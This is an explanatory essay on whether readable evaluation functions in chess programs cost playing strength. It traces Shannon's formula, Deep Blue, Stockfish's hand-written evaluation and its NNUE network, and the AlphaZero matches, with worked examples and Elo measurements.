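# Does an explainable evaluation cost a game-playing program strength?

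## What an evaluation function is and what it means to understand one

An evaluation function is the part of a game-playing program that assigns a number to how good a position is for one side, without looking further ahead. Programmers have written these functions for chess since about 1950, and for decades they built them from things chess players already talk about: material, pawn structure and king safety. The strongest chess programs now compute the number with neural networks, whose weights are learned in training and mostly don't correspond to anything a player could name. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe this as an exchange: the programs play much better, but people find the new evaluations hard to interpret. Salamone, in an essay on chess programs for a university course, writes more bluntly that interpretability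 was sacrificed to speed and playing strength. Nobody disputes that the two changes happened together. It is harder to settle whether programs had to become less interpretable to get stronger, and the answer depends on what counts as understanding an evaluation and how one measures its effect on playing strength.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess program chooses its move by search, which means trying out sequences of moves and comparing the evaluations of the positions they lead to. It needs evaluations because it cannot, in practice, follow every sequence to the end of the game. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) calculates that, with about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are some 10^120 sequences. A machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. So the program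 stops after a limited number of moves and evaluates the positions it has reached.

The program then works backwards. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine final positions, each with its own evaluation. Black wants a low number, so a White move is worth only the lowest of the three evaluations that can follow it. These minimums are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. This rule is called minimax, and a deeper search applies it at every level. Modern programs cut away most of the tree. Stockfish, a free program that has long led most rating lists, evaluates millions of positions a second but still discards more than 90% of the moves, according to its documentation.

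Search and evaluation do different jobs. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, gives a position with equal material in which White looks slightly better at most, but calculating a few moves ahead reveals a bishop sacrifice that wins by force. The evaluation doesn't need to contain that fact, because search finds it. His opposite example is a blocked position from a 2008 game between the program Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Rybka avoided a draw by repetition because it was ahead in material, but the pawn structure meant that trying to win would lose, and Nakamura won the game.

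### A weighted sum, worked by hand

The simplest useful evaluation is a weighted sum. The program measures some properties of the position, called features, multiplies each by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. If x₁ is White's count of the first feature, y₁ is Black's and w₁ is the weight, the value of a position is

value = w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + …

with one term for each feature. In Shannon's example a queen has weight 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled pawn (two on one file), backward pawn (left behind by its neighbours) or isolated pawn (no friendly pawn on either adjacent file) costs its owner half a point. Each legal move a side has, which is Shannon's measure of mobility, earns it a tenth of a point. The king's weight is 200, which only has to outweigh everything else, so that losing the king means losing the game. Shannon called the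 weights for weak pawns and mobility rough estimates and left room for more terms.

Take an endgame in which White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a3, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on d5 and pawns on e6, f7, g7 and h6. (Letters name the files from White's left, numbers the ranks from White's side.) It is White's turn. The terms that matter are these:

| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
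|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5.0 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Isolated pawns | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 18 | 17 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | | +1.6 |

White is better by a little over a pawn and a half, mostly because a rook is worth more than a knight.

If White's rook takes the knight, the same formula gives +5.8, and a program that looked only one move ahead would play the capture. But Black's pawn on e6 then takes the rook, and the value drops to 0 because each side has four pawns, one of them isolated, and nine legal moves. A program that looks at Black's replies therefore scores the capture at 0 and prefers a move such as pushing the h-pawn one square, after which no reply brings White's score below +1.6. This is why Shannon warned that such a formula is meaningful only in quiet positions, and relied on search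 to resolve exchanges in progress.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

A person can understand an evaluation function in more than one sense. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties, and he separated them. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and work through the whole computation in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if every input and every weight has a meaning a person can grasp, so that in a weighted sum a person can see how much each named term contributed. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of the output produced by a separate method after training, and the model itself may stay as obscure as before. An evaluation with either of the first two properties is interpretable by design.

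Shannon's formula has both properties, but a formula can be decomposable without being simple enough for a person to work through. Suppose it instead had one weight for every kind of piece on every square, one for every pair of these placements and one for every triple. It would have about 75 million weights, of which 5,488 would apply in the opening position, with 32 pieces on the board. Each weight would still have a plain name (white rook on d1, black knight on d5, black pawn on e6), and the program could print its contribution beside that name, so the formula would still be decomposable. But nobody could do the sum at the board or remember the weights well enough to predict the result. Lipton made the same point about linear models in general, which with enough terms can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still makes this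 distinction, and counts large additive models as decomposable even where the computation is heavy.

An evaluation function can also be easy to compute even though its score can't be split into points for each feature. If a short formula multiplied material by mobility, a schoolchild could compute it, but no specific number of points would come from material.

Even a readable weight can be misinterpreted, because its value depends on which other terms are in the function. Lipton gives the example of flu risk, whose association with vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. In chess, a rook on an open file has more legal moves, so adding a term for open files would probably change the best weight for mobility, even though mobility matters as much as before.

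People don't necessarily make good use of a readable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein (2018) ran randomized experiments with 3,800 people, who saw models that behaved identically but differed in the number of features and in whether their workings were visible. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in.

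Post-hoc explanation doesn't change the model, so it is easy to add, but it is also easy to get wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the actions and a second learned to describe strategy in words by imitating human players' explanations. The second model's explanations could be plausible without being faithful to what the first model computed.

The discussion so far concerns the evaluation of one position, but a program chooses its move by comparing millions of positions. Even with Shannon's formula, a person who could check any single evaluation might be able to explain the move only by pointing to the line of play the program predicted.

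### Measuring strength

Chess players and programmers measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger side 0.64 of a point per game, 200 points gives 0.76, and 400 points gives 0.91. (The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has 0.92 for the last.) The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, prefers "points expectation" to "win probability", and the distinction matters a good deal for programs. A score of 0.64 may mean 64 wins and 36 losses in a hundred games, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

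Strong programs draw nearly all their games with one another from balanced positions, and draws squeeze the scale. The Stockfish documentation gives the case of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is plainly the better program, yet the formula puts the gap at only about 60 points; the 21 decisive games alone would put it near 390. Testers therefore often start games from openings that already favour one side. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, shows how much the choice matters for the gap between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14:

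| Time per side | Openings that favour one side | More balanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 165 | 108 |
| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | 164 | 72 |

Every cell compares the same two programs. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as its successor to play on level terms at the faster speed, and about sixteen times as much at the slower speed, so the fall from 108 to 72 does not mean that the older version is catching up. The Computer Chess Index (2026) also shows the gap between Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12, which introduced a neural network, shrinking from 168 points to 90 as thinking time grows.

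A program's rating also depends on its opponents. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a large network that plays chess without search. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but a lower rating against other programs. Ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, and measuring the gap between top programs accurately typically takes tens of thousands of games.

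### Three versions of the trade-off claim

The claim that interpretability reduces a program's strength can mean that no interpretable evaluation can match the best opaque one, that none built so far has matched it, or that explaining an opaque evaluation weakens it. People switch between these claims, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The claim of impossibility does not hold for every game. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and a short rule, which Shannon cites, evaluates every position perfectly, so no neural network could improve on it. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Shannon thought that chess would probably never have such a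 rule because its own rules are too arbitrary and complicated, but that judgement is only about chess, and each game has to be judged separately.

A more general argument comes from Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They did not try to define interpretability. They supposed that somebody had already sorted the available models into interpretable and not, and asked what follows from using only the interpretable ones. Call the full set H, the interpretable subset H_I, and the expected error of a model h on new cases R(h). Then

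min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

because every model in H_I is also in H. Restricting the choice cannot improve the best attainable result. But the sign is "less than or equal", and the restriction costs nothing if some interpretable model is as good as any, which is likelier if, as some researchers hold, many problems have a great many equally good models. Dziugaite and colleagues had in mind models that sort cases into classes, but this step needs only a set and its subset, so it applies just as well to evaluations ranked by playing strength.

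In practice, training has limited data and does not find the best model in the set. The chosen model's error is the error of the best model plus the amount by which the chosen model falls short of it. A large set contains more models that fit the data by luck, so the shortfall can be larger. When data are scarce, moving to the smaller set of interpretable models may reduce the shortfall by more than it raises the best available error, and the interpretable model then has the lower error overall. This advantage shrinks as data become plentiful. It should matter little in chess, where programs can produce huge numbers of training games by playing themselves, and more in a hospital with a few hundred patient records.

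A good readable model may also be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule easily, but if a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no efficient method can learn every such rule in that form. An efficient method can learn an equivalent formula, but that formula is far longer. Likewise, a readable evaluation as strong as a network might exist but be impractical to find, so repeated failures to find one would not prove that it is impossible.

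The effect of explanation on playing strength depends largely on when the explanation happens. If a separate method inspects a network after training, the program plays exactly as before, which Lipton considers the attraction of post-hoc methods. If developers change the training to make the network easier to explain, they are choosing from a smaller set of networks, and the inequality applies again.

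### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A match between two programs tests each program as a whole, so it can't by itself show whether any interpretable evaluation built so far is as strong as the best opaque one. Comparing the evaluations requires running both inside the same search, with everything else held fixed. Even then, the search may suit one of them better, because developers tune its rules for discarding moves to the evaluation they have.

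An evaluation function's speed affects a program's strength separately from how accurately it judges positions. Stockfish's network saves time by updating its sums after each move instead of recomputing them. *Useful data* records that when the developers switched this shortcut off, the program examined 46% fewer positions a second and lost about 68 Elo points, with the same network. A readable but slow evaluation could show a gap of that size without judging any position less accurately. Giving both sides the same number of positions to evaluate, instead of the same time, isolates the quality of the evaluation but hides the disadvantage of a slow one, so a careful comparison would report results from both tests.

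Hardware raises the same problem on a larger scale. In one test, Stockfish gained about 218 points from eight times the thinking time, so a faster machine can hide a large gap between programs or create a false one. There is also no natural way to equate the hardware of Stockfish, which runs on ordinary processors, with that of programs whose larger networks need graphics cards.

Data and development effort are the hardest to equalise, and reports of matches seldom mention them. A network trained on billions of positions has an advantage over a formula with guessed weights, but tuning those weights by computer on the same positions would give the formula part of that advantage. Development effort can favour either the network or the formula. Around 200 people have contributed to Stockfish, according to Salamone, and they set the weights of its hand-written evaluation by testing them in games.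 A readable evaluation that one researcher wrote in a few months would differ from a mature network in many ways besides readability.

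## How readable hand-written chess evaluations were, from Deep Blue to Stockfish 11

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, had a hand-written evaluation, as did every release of Stockfish up to Stockfish 11 in January 2020. Both evaluations were much larger than Shannon's formula and used terms a chess player would recognise. It's less clear how well anyone understood the numbers attached to those terms.

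### Deep Blue's evaluation in silicon

Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their first match, in 1996, but Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, concludes that speed alone was not enough, and for the rematch his design team put knowledge first and speed second. According to the design slides at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, the aim was to include every evaluation term from chess books, plus a term for every known weakness of computers.

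The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips, each with about 66,000 logic gates for evaluation. The fast part of the evaluation took one clock cycle and computed the large, easy terms, such as the value of each piece on its square and whether a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way forward) could outrun the enemy king. The slow part took 11 cycles. It scanned the board file by file and looked up values for pins, pawn structure, trapped pieces, king safety and many other concepts. King safety could need three evaluations, for castling kingside, castling queenside and staying in the centre. The chip then averaged them, with weights that depended on how easy it was to castle and how safe each destination was.

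Hsu thought Deep Blue's evaluation function was probably more complicated than any in the computer chess literature. *Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, lists roughly 8,000 features, some as specific as one kind of piece on one square, and reports that most of the weights were set by hand. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to evaluate a single position as the chip did, so the special hardware made such a detailed evaluation practical.

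The circuits fixed which features the chip could detect, but software could set each weight separately, and the team changed some weights between games of the 1997 match. Hsu remarks that he didn't need to play chess well, because he only had to know whether a feature mattered. After the 1996 defeat, IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve Deep Blue's chess knowledge.

Chess programs usually reward a rook on an open file, one without pawns. Deep Blue also had a term for a "potentially open file", which, in Hsu's account as retold by Klein, gave a rook credit for standing on a file that some sequence of captures could open later. Hsu describes how the term guided Deep Blue to the best squares for its rooks in one position. Such a term can produce rook moves like those Deep Blue made in the second game of the rematch without anything resembling a plan. Spectators couldn't see these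 terms, and The Independent, reporting on those moves, assumed that the machine had worked out the plan from first principles.

Anyone on the team could therefore read this evaluation term by term, but the chip didn't compute every term for every position. If the fast estimate was already decisively good or bad, the chip skipped the slow part, which it computed for only about 15% of positions at realistic search depths. For the other 85%, it never worked out pins or king safety. It used only a rough estimate of the slow part's result, based on the slow scores of recently evaluated positions, to help decide whether it could skip the full calculation.

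### The terms of Stockfish's evaluation

Stockfish's code is public, so its evaluation can be inspected more closely. The copy of Stockfish 12 in the archive of Debian, a Linux distribution, still contains the hand-written evaluation, with some changes since Stockfish 11. By then a neural network had begun to replace it. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether in 2023. *Remove classical evaluation*, Next Chess Move's record of that change, calls the old evaluation "probably the best of its class".

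Stockfish 11 can print its evaluation of a position as a table of named rows. Most weights in the code come in pairs, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame. They are in internal units, with a pawn in the endgame worth a little over 200.

| Row | What it measures | Examples (middlegame / endgame) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Pieces and pawns, and the squares they stand on | |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops | |
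| Pawns | Weak and strong pawn formations | |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens (four rows) | How well each piece is placed | Rook on an open file: 48 / 27 |
| Mobility | Squares each piece can usefully reach | Knight with no squares: −62 / −81; with eight: 33 / 25 |
| King safety | Pawn shelter and enemy attacks near the king | |
| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces | Attack by a safe pawn: 173 / 94 |
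| Passed pawns | How far each has advanced | Second rank: 9 / 28; seventh: 277 / 260 |
| Space | Room behind a side's own pawns, if many pieces remain | |
| Winnable | How easily an advantage can become a win | |

Material matters most. The imbalance row adjusts the material score because a piece's value depends on which other pieces are on the board. For example, Chessprogramming wiki's *Material* puts the bonus for a pair of bishops at up to half a pawn. The code that combines the rows is simple. A University of Vermont course page reproduces the middlegame part, which is little more than a series of additions. Nearly every line takes White's score for one group of features and subtracts Black's, which the same function calculates with the colours reversed.

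The program then blends the middlegame total MG with the endgame total EG:

score = p × MG + (1 − p) × EG

p = (M − 3915) / (15258 − 3915)

Here M is the total value of all pieces other than pawns and kings, and the program keeps p between 0 and 1. The two limits are quoted from *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, a programmers' discussion that began when somebody asked what they were based on. With most pieces on the board, p is 1 and only the middlegame weights count. As pieces come off, the program gradually shifts to the endgame weights. The method was common, and the Chessprogramming wiki's sample program does the same thing with a scale of 24 steps.

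### One position, row by row

The endgame from the previous section (White: king g1, rook d1, pawns a3, f2, g2, h2; Black: king g8, knight d5, pawns e6, f7, g7, h6) shows how the table works. With the weights in the Debian copy, four of the rows come out as follows (middlegame / endgame):

| Row | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights | 0 / 0 | 32 / 7 | −32 / −7 |
| Rooks | 48 / 27 | 0 / 0 | +48 / +27 |
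| Mobility | 40 / 134 | 22 / 17 | +18 / +117 |
| Passed pawns | 15 / 31 | 0 / 0 | +15 / +31 |
| Sum of these rows | 103 / 192 | 54 / 24 | +49 / +168 |

The knight is on an outpost because a pawn on e6 protects it and no white pawn can ever attack it. The outpost adds 56 / 34. The knight is also three squares from its own king, and a penalty of 8 / 9 per square reduces this to 32 / 7. White's rook gets the full bonus for an open file, and the pawn on a3 is a passed pawn on its third rank.

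Mobility is a little harder to work out because the program doesn't count every square a piece attacks. White's rook attacks ten squares, but the program leaves out g1, where White's king stands, and d5, which a black pawn guards. The remaining eight give the rook a bonus of 40 / 134. Black's knight attacks eight squares, but white pawns guard b4 and e3, so only six count, for a bonus of 22 / 17.

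With only a rook and a knight left, M is below the lower limit, so p is 0 and the endgame numbers count in full. These four rows put White ahead by 168 units, or about 0.8 of a pawn, on top of the much larger advantage of a rook for a knight. If enough other pieces had remained to make p one half, the same rows would have been worth about 109 units. Shannon's formula gave White a tenth of a pawn for mobility in this position, while Stockfish's gives more than half a pawn. Someone who knows the rules of chess can check this with a pencil, but working through the whole table would take a long time, and nobody could do it during a game. In Lipton's terms, the evaluation was largely decomposable but not simulatable.

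### Where the numbers came from

A person can read that a rook with eight squares scores 134 in the endgame, but not why the score is 134 rather than 120. Chess theory doesn't supply such numbers. When MahmoudUthman asked other programmers in *King saftey ->attack units -> safetyTable* how to choose the values for attacks on a king, Arasan's developer told him he would have to find them by experiment or automatic tuning.

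Automatic tuning can work from stored games. The programmer collects many quiet positions together with the results of the games they came from, writing R = 1 for a White win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If v is the evaluation of a position, a curve like the Elo formula turns it into a predicted result, and the computer looks for the weights that make the average error smallest:

error = average of (R − 1 / (1 + 10^(−kv/400)))²

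The constant k matches the scale of the evaluation to the scale of the results. Another method uses no stored positions. The computer changes many weights at once in random directions, plays games between the two resulting versions, and moves the weights a little towards the version that scored better. Stockfish's developers used this second method extensively. In both methods, a person chooses and names the features, and the computer finds weights that fit the results or win games, without giving a reason for them.

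Game results also decided what stayed in the evaluation. In April 2018 the developers wanted to remove a restriction from a rule that scales scores in endgames. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180429-0526* (2018) reports that the simpler version won 9,999 fast games and lost 9,930, with 29,509 draws. In slower games it won 15,113 and lost 15,110, with 71,222 draws. These results, from more than 150,000 games, were enough to pass, because the test checked only whether the program would play noticeably worse without the restriction. Such a test favours readability in one respect, because a simplification doesn't have to make the program stronger, whereas a new term does.

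Tuning can also give a term a weight that doesn't match its name. The Stockfish code has a term called BadOutpost, for a knight on an outpost near the edge of the board with little to attack. A comment describes it as a reduced bonus, which fits the middlegame, where it scores −7 and an ordinary outpost scores 56. In the endgame, however, the bad outpost scores 36 and the ordinary one 34. That difference is about a hundredth of a pawn and may well be noise, but somebody who relied on the name would expect the bad outpost to score lower. Similarly, a rook's attack on a poorly defended knight earns 68 in the endgame, while its attack on a queen earns 43. This may be because search usually finds a move that saves the queen, but that is a guess made after the fact.

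### Terms that depend on one another

The rows are added together, but some of the calculations within them involve more than addition. A bishop loses points for each of its own side's pawns on squares of its colour, and the program multiplies that penalty by a number that grows when pawns block the centre. A rook trapped by its own king loses points only if it has three or fewer squares available, and it loses twice as many if the king can no longer castle. As a result, neither a pawn on the bishop's colour nor the loss of castling rights has a fixed value in points.

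King safety is the clearest case. Programs typically add up points for each sign of an attack, then convert the total into a penalty that grows faster than the total. Chessprogramming wiki's *King Safety* gives a table from a Stockfish formula, in hundredths of a pawn. A total of 10 gives a penalty of 18, 20 gives 68 and 40 gives 260, up to a maximum of 500. This matches how players think, since one attacker is seldom dangerous and several together often are. But if two attackers contribute 10 points each, whichever is counted first adds 18 to the penalty and the other adds 50. The penalty as a whole has a clear meaning, but each attacker's share of it depends on the order of counting.

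Separate rows can also overlap. In *The value of an evaluation function*, bpfliegel argued that features should be as independent of one another as possible, as in signal processing. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, agreed in the same forum discussion but thought this was hard to achieve with ordinary chess knowledge, which is redundant. In the worked position, White's rook earns points twice for much the same thing. It gets 27 for the open file and 134 for its squares, three of which it has only because no white pawn stands in front of it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, hidden dependencies like this can make an evaluation hard to maintain.

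The named terms were still useful. A developer could set one to zero and play the program against itself to see what changed, or print the table to find which row caused a strange score. One user in the discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* matched the rows to the positional elements of Wilhelm Steinitz, the nineteenth-century world champion, and wanted to switch them on and off to imitate players of different levels. Another replied that nobody had considered these evaluations human-like and that they had always produced typical computer play. Both can be right, because a player may recognise every row of the table but never weigh them as the program does.

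Human experts couldn't always supply the missing reasons either. Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with a bad positional move, hoping to turn the answer into a fix. According to Klein, the player could only reply that one just doesn't play like that. A hand-written evaluation contains only the chess knowledge that somebody managed to put into words, and strong players evidently know more than that.

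### What the terms were worth

Developers can estimate how much a term adds to playing strength by switching it off and playing a match against the full program. VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, tested the parts of Stockfish's search this way, with 60,000 games for each part and a statistical error of about 1.8 Elo points. The project compiled similar estimates for its evaluation terms and warned that they could go out of date. FauziAkram (2020), in *Elo Worth in King Danger*, added an estimate to the code for each ingredient of the king-safety calculation, to guide people who wanted to simplify or tune it.

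Such estimates measure how much strength a term adds to the rest of the program, which may be far less than it would add alone. A programmer named Roberson made this point in the discussion that bpfliegel joined, saying that mobility probably adds a different amount to an evaluation that otherwise only counts pieces than to one that is already complete. If two terms can stand in for each other, switching off either may barely weaken the program, while switching off both weakens it a lot. So the estimates for single terms need not add up to the value of the whole evaluation.

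Ed Schröder, the author of the program Rebel, ran matches of this kind. He was surprised that his terms for doubled, isolated and backward pawns and for pawn formation added only 2 percentage points to the score, or 14 to 15 Elo points. His terms for passed pawns added 13.6 percentage points, which is about 97 Elo points by the Elo formula. Schröder could not tell whether the low figure for pawn structure was normal or the result of a bug or poor tuning. Although he had written the terms and could read them all, he needed a match to find out how much they mattered.

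Other tests removed nearly all of the evaluation. Roberson reduced his program's evaluation to a count of the pieces and found that the stripped version was about 600 Elo points weaker, which corresponds to a score of about 3% against the full version. This was despite the stripped version searching two to three plies deeper on average because its evaluation was simpler (a ply is one move by one side). Hyatt repeated the experiment with Crafty, over more games, and got nearly the same result. A programmer of Komodo, one of the leading commercial programs, later estimated the loss at 500 to 600 points, although his stripped version kept something like a table of values for each piece on each square.

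Diep's programmer thought 600 points was much too low. He would have expected a program that only counts pieces to score nothing, and he guessed that the gap for Diep was about 1,700 points. In Schröder's match, the stripped program won one game and drew five out of 347, a score of 1%, which implies a gap of roughly 800 points. A single extra win or loss would have moved that estimate by about 50 points, so a match this lopsided can show that the gap is very large but can't measure it well.

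These are informal forum posts by programmers who tested their own programs, and most omit the conditions of play. Each program's search also suited the full evaluation better than the stripped one. Still, several people found gaps of 500 points or more in different programs, and these weaknesses in the tests are unlikely to explain all of that. Named chess knowledge made these programs much stronger, and two or three extra plies of search did not make up for its absence.

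But more knowledge didn't always make a program stronger. Klein points to Fruit, an open-source program with a fairly simple evaluation, which beat many competitors because it could search deeper. The stripping tests also compare a readable evaluation with a cruder but still readable one, so they show how much strength chess concepts added to a program, but not how much a program loses by being limited to them.

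### From the evaluation to the move

Even a complete table of evaluation terms describes only one position, and the choice of move depends on many. For example, Klein gave Rebel 8, a program from 1996, a position from the second game of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. Deep Blue had moved its bishop to e4 instead of going after a pawn with its queen, and Kasparov alleged that a human had intervened. Rebel at first ranked going after the pawn highest, and the bishop move wasn't among its four best lines. After a few hours, it ranked the bishop move first. The evaluation function was the same throughout, so the change came entirely from the search.

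*Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) gives figures for a more extreme case, a composed endgame known as Plaskett's puzzle. After 77 seconds, at a nominal depth of 30 plies, Stockfish 14 put White 2.84 pawns behind and did not list the winning move among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it ranked that move first and put White 3.99 pawns ahead. Stockfish 14 had a neural network, but a readable evaluation would not have explained the reversal either, because the cause was probably a rule in the search. Stockfish searches moves that look unpromising less deeply than the rest, and the solution includes a sacrifice that leaves White behind in material.

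To explain a move, a person therefore needs the line of play the program expects, the table for its final position, and some account of why the alternatives were worse. The table can show that the final position is good because of, for example, a passed pawn on the seventh rank, but not which of several million other positions ruled out a more natural move, or which moves the search never examined properly.

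Kasparov's team had none of this information when they tried to explain a strange rook move near the end of the first game in 1997. After deep analysis, they concluded that Deep Blue must have seen a forced mate 20 or more moves ahead. According to Hsu, a bug caused the move.

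## What Stockfish gained by replacing its hand-written evaluation with a neural network

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 by 64 points to 36 without losing a game. AlphaZero evaluated positions only with a neural network, trained on games it had played against itself. Stockfish's developers added a network of their own in 2020 and deleted their hand-written evaluation in 2023. Stockfish's change is better evidence than AlphaZero's victory of how much strength a program loses by using a readable evaluation, because for three years the same program could play with either evaluation.

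### AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in nearly every part. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and assigns a probability to each legal move. The search uses these probabilities to decide which lines to follow. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

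AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 of Google's TPUs, which are chips for running neural networks. Training adjusted the network's weights to better predict the results of those games and the moves its search had preferred. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. In The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), the AI researcher and international chess master José Camacho Collados said the same training would have taken roughly two years on a single chip.

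The match conditions drew more criticism. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers reported the objections of Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't use its time management, although its developers had put a lot of work into recognising the moves that need more time. Romstad also objected that the version was a year old, ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had a hash table that was much too small. The hash table is the memory in which a program stores positions it has already searched, and a programmer in the forum discussion *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that Stockfish was overwriting its one gigabyte about once a second. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" and expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions.

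DeepMind then played a longer match under conditions closer to those of a computer tournament. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported the result in *AlphaZero*, and ChessBase gave further details of Stockfish's settings.

| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 0.640 | 0.575 |
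| Gap by the Elo formula | 100 | 52 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |

ChessBase put the gap in the second match at 104 points, but the published score implies only half that. Fairer conditions may not explain the whole drop from the first match, because longer games also produce more draws, which narrow the measured gap. AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book. Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) quotes DeepMind's rules for further matches in which Stockfish kept its three hours and AlphaZero had only a fraction of that.

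AlphaZero was clearly stronger than Stockfish, but it also used a different search and different hardware, and its network chose which moves to examine as well as evaluating positions. Stockfish's developers could not have used a network that large because their search depended on evaluating tens of millions of positions a second on ordinary processors, and the network would have been far too slow.

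### How an efficiently updatable network works

Stockfish adopted an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess, and Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, built it into Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept. The archived wiki page *Stockfish NNUE* and cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describe the 2020 version in detail.

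Each input is 1 if a particular king and one other piece are on particular squares, such as White's king on g1 and a white rook on d1, and 0 otherwise. There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and 10 kinds of piece, since the network distinguishes a side's own pieces from the opponent's and leaves out the kings. With one unused slot per king square left over from shogi, that makes 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs for each king. The rook-against-knight endgame of the previous sections has ten pieces other than kings, so for each king, ten inputs are 1 and the other 41,014 are 0.

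Every input comes with a list of 256 weights. For each king, the first layer adds up the lists of the inputs that are 1:

a = b + W(rook d1) + W(pawn a3) + … + W(knight d5) + …

Here a is a list of 256 numbers, each W is the list for one piece given where the king stands, and b is a fixed list of starting values. When the rook moves from d1 to d4, the program doesn't repeat the whole sum. It takes away one list and adds another:

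new a = a − W(rook d1) + W(rook d4)

If the rook captures the knight on d5 instead, the program also subtracts the knight's list. It has to add up a king's numbers afresh only when that king moves, because the move changes all of the king's inputs. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, but after most moves the program needs only two or three of the lists for each king.

The rest of the network is much smaller, because the program has to compute it in full for every position. The program joins the two lists into one list of 512 numbers, with the list for the side to move first, and clips them by replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 127 with 127. It then computes 32 weighted sums of these numbers, scales and clips the results, and repeats the step on those results to get 32 new numbers. A weighted sum of these gives the evaluation. These later layers have about 17,500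 weights and starting values in total.

Clipping makes the network hard to read. Without it, all the layers would collapse into one weighted sum. A rook on d1 would have a fixed value whenever the kings stood on g1 and g8, and a person could look that value up. The table would be enormous but decomposable in Lipton's sense. With clipping, a change to one of the 512 numbers may have its full effect or none, depending on whether the number is already at a limit, which in turn depends on the other pieces. The 256 numbers computed from the plainly named inputs have no names of their own.

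The network also has no input for some information that the rules of chess require, such as the right to castle or whether a pawn has just moved two squares. It only has to be a fast approximation, because the search applies the actual rules.

### What the network learned from

Stockfish's developers needed a target score for each position used to train the network. According to cp4space, they got these scores by having the existing program search from a large number of positions. They then trained the network to approximate the scores without any search.

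Suppose Black can fork White's king and rook in two moves. The hand-written evaluation has no term for that danger, but a search using it finds the fork and returns a score that includes the lost rook. A network trained on many such scores can learn to score similar positions low for White without searching. Each training score summarises thousands of evaluations, so producing the data takes far more computing than training the network on it.

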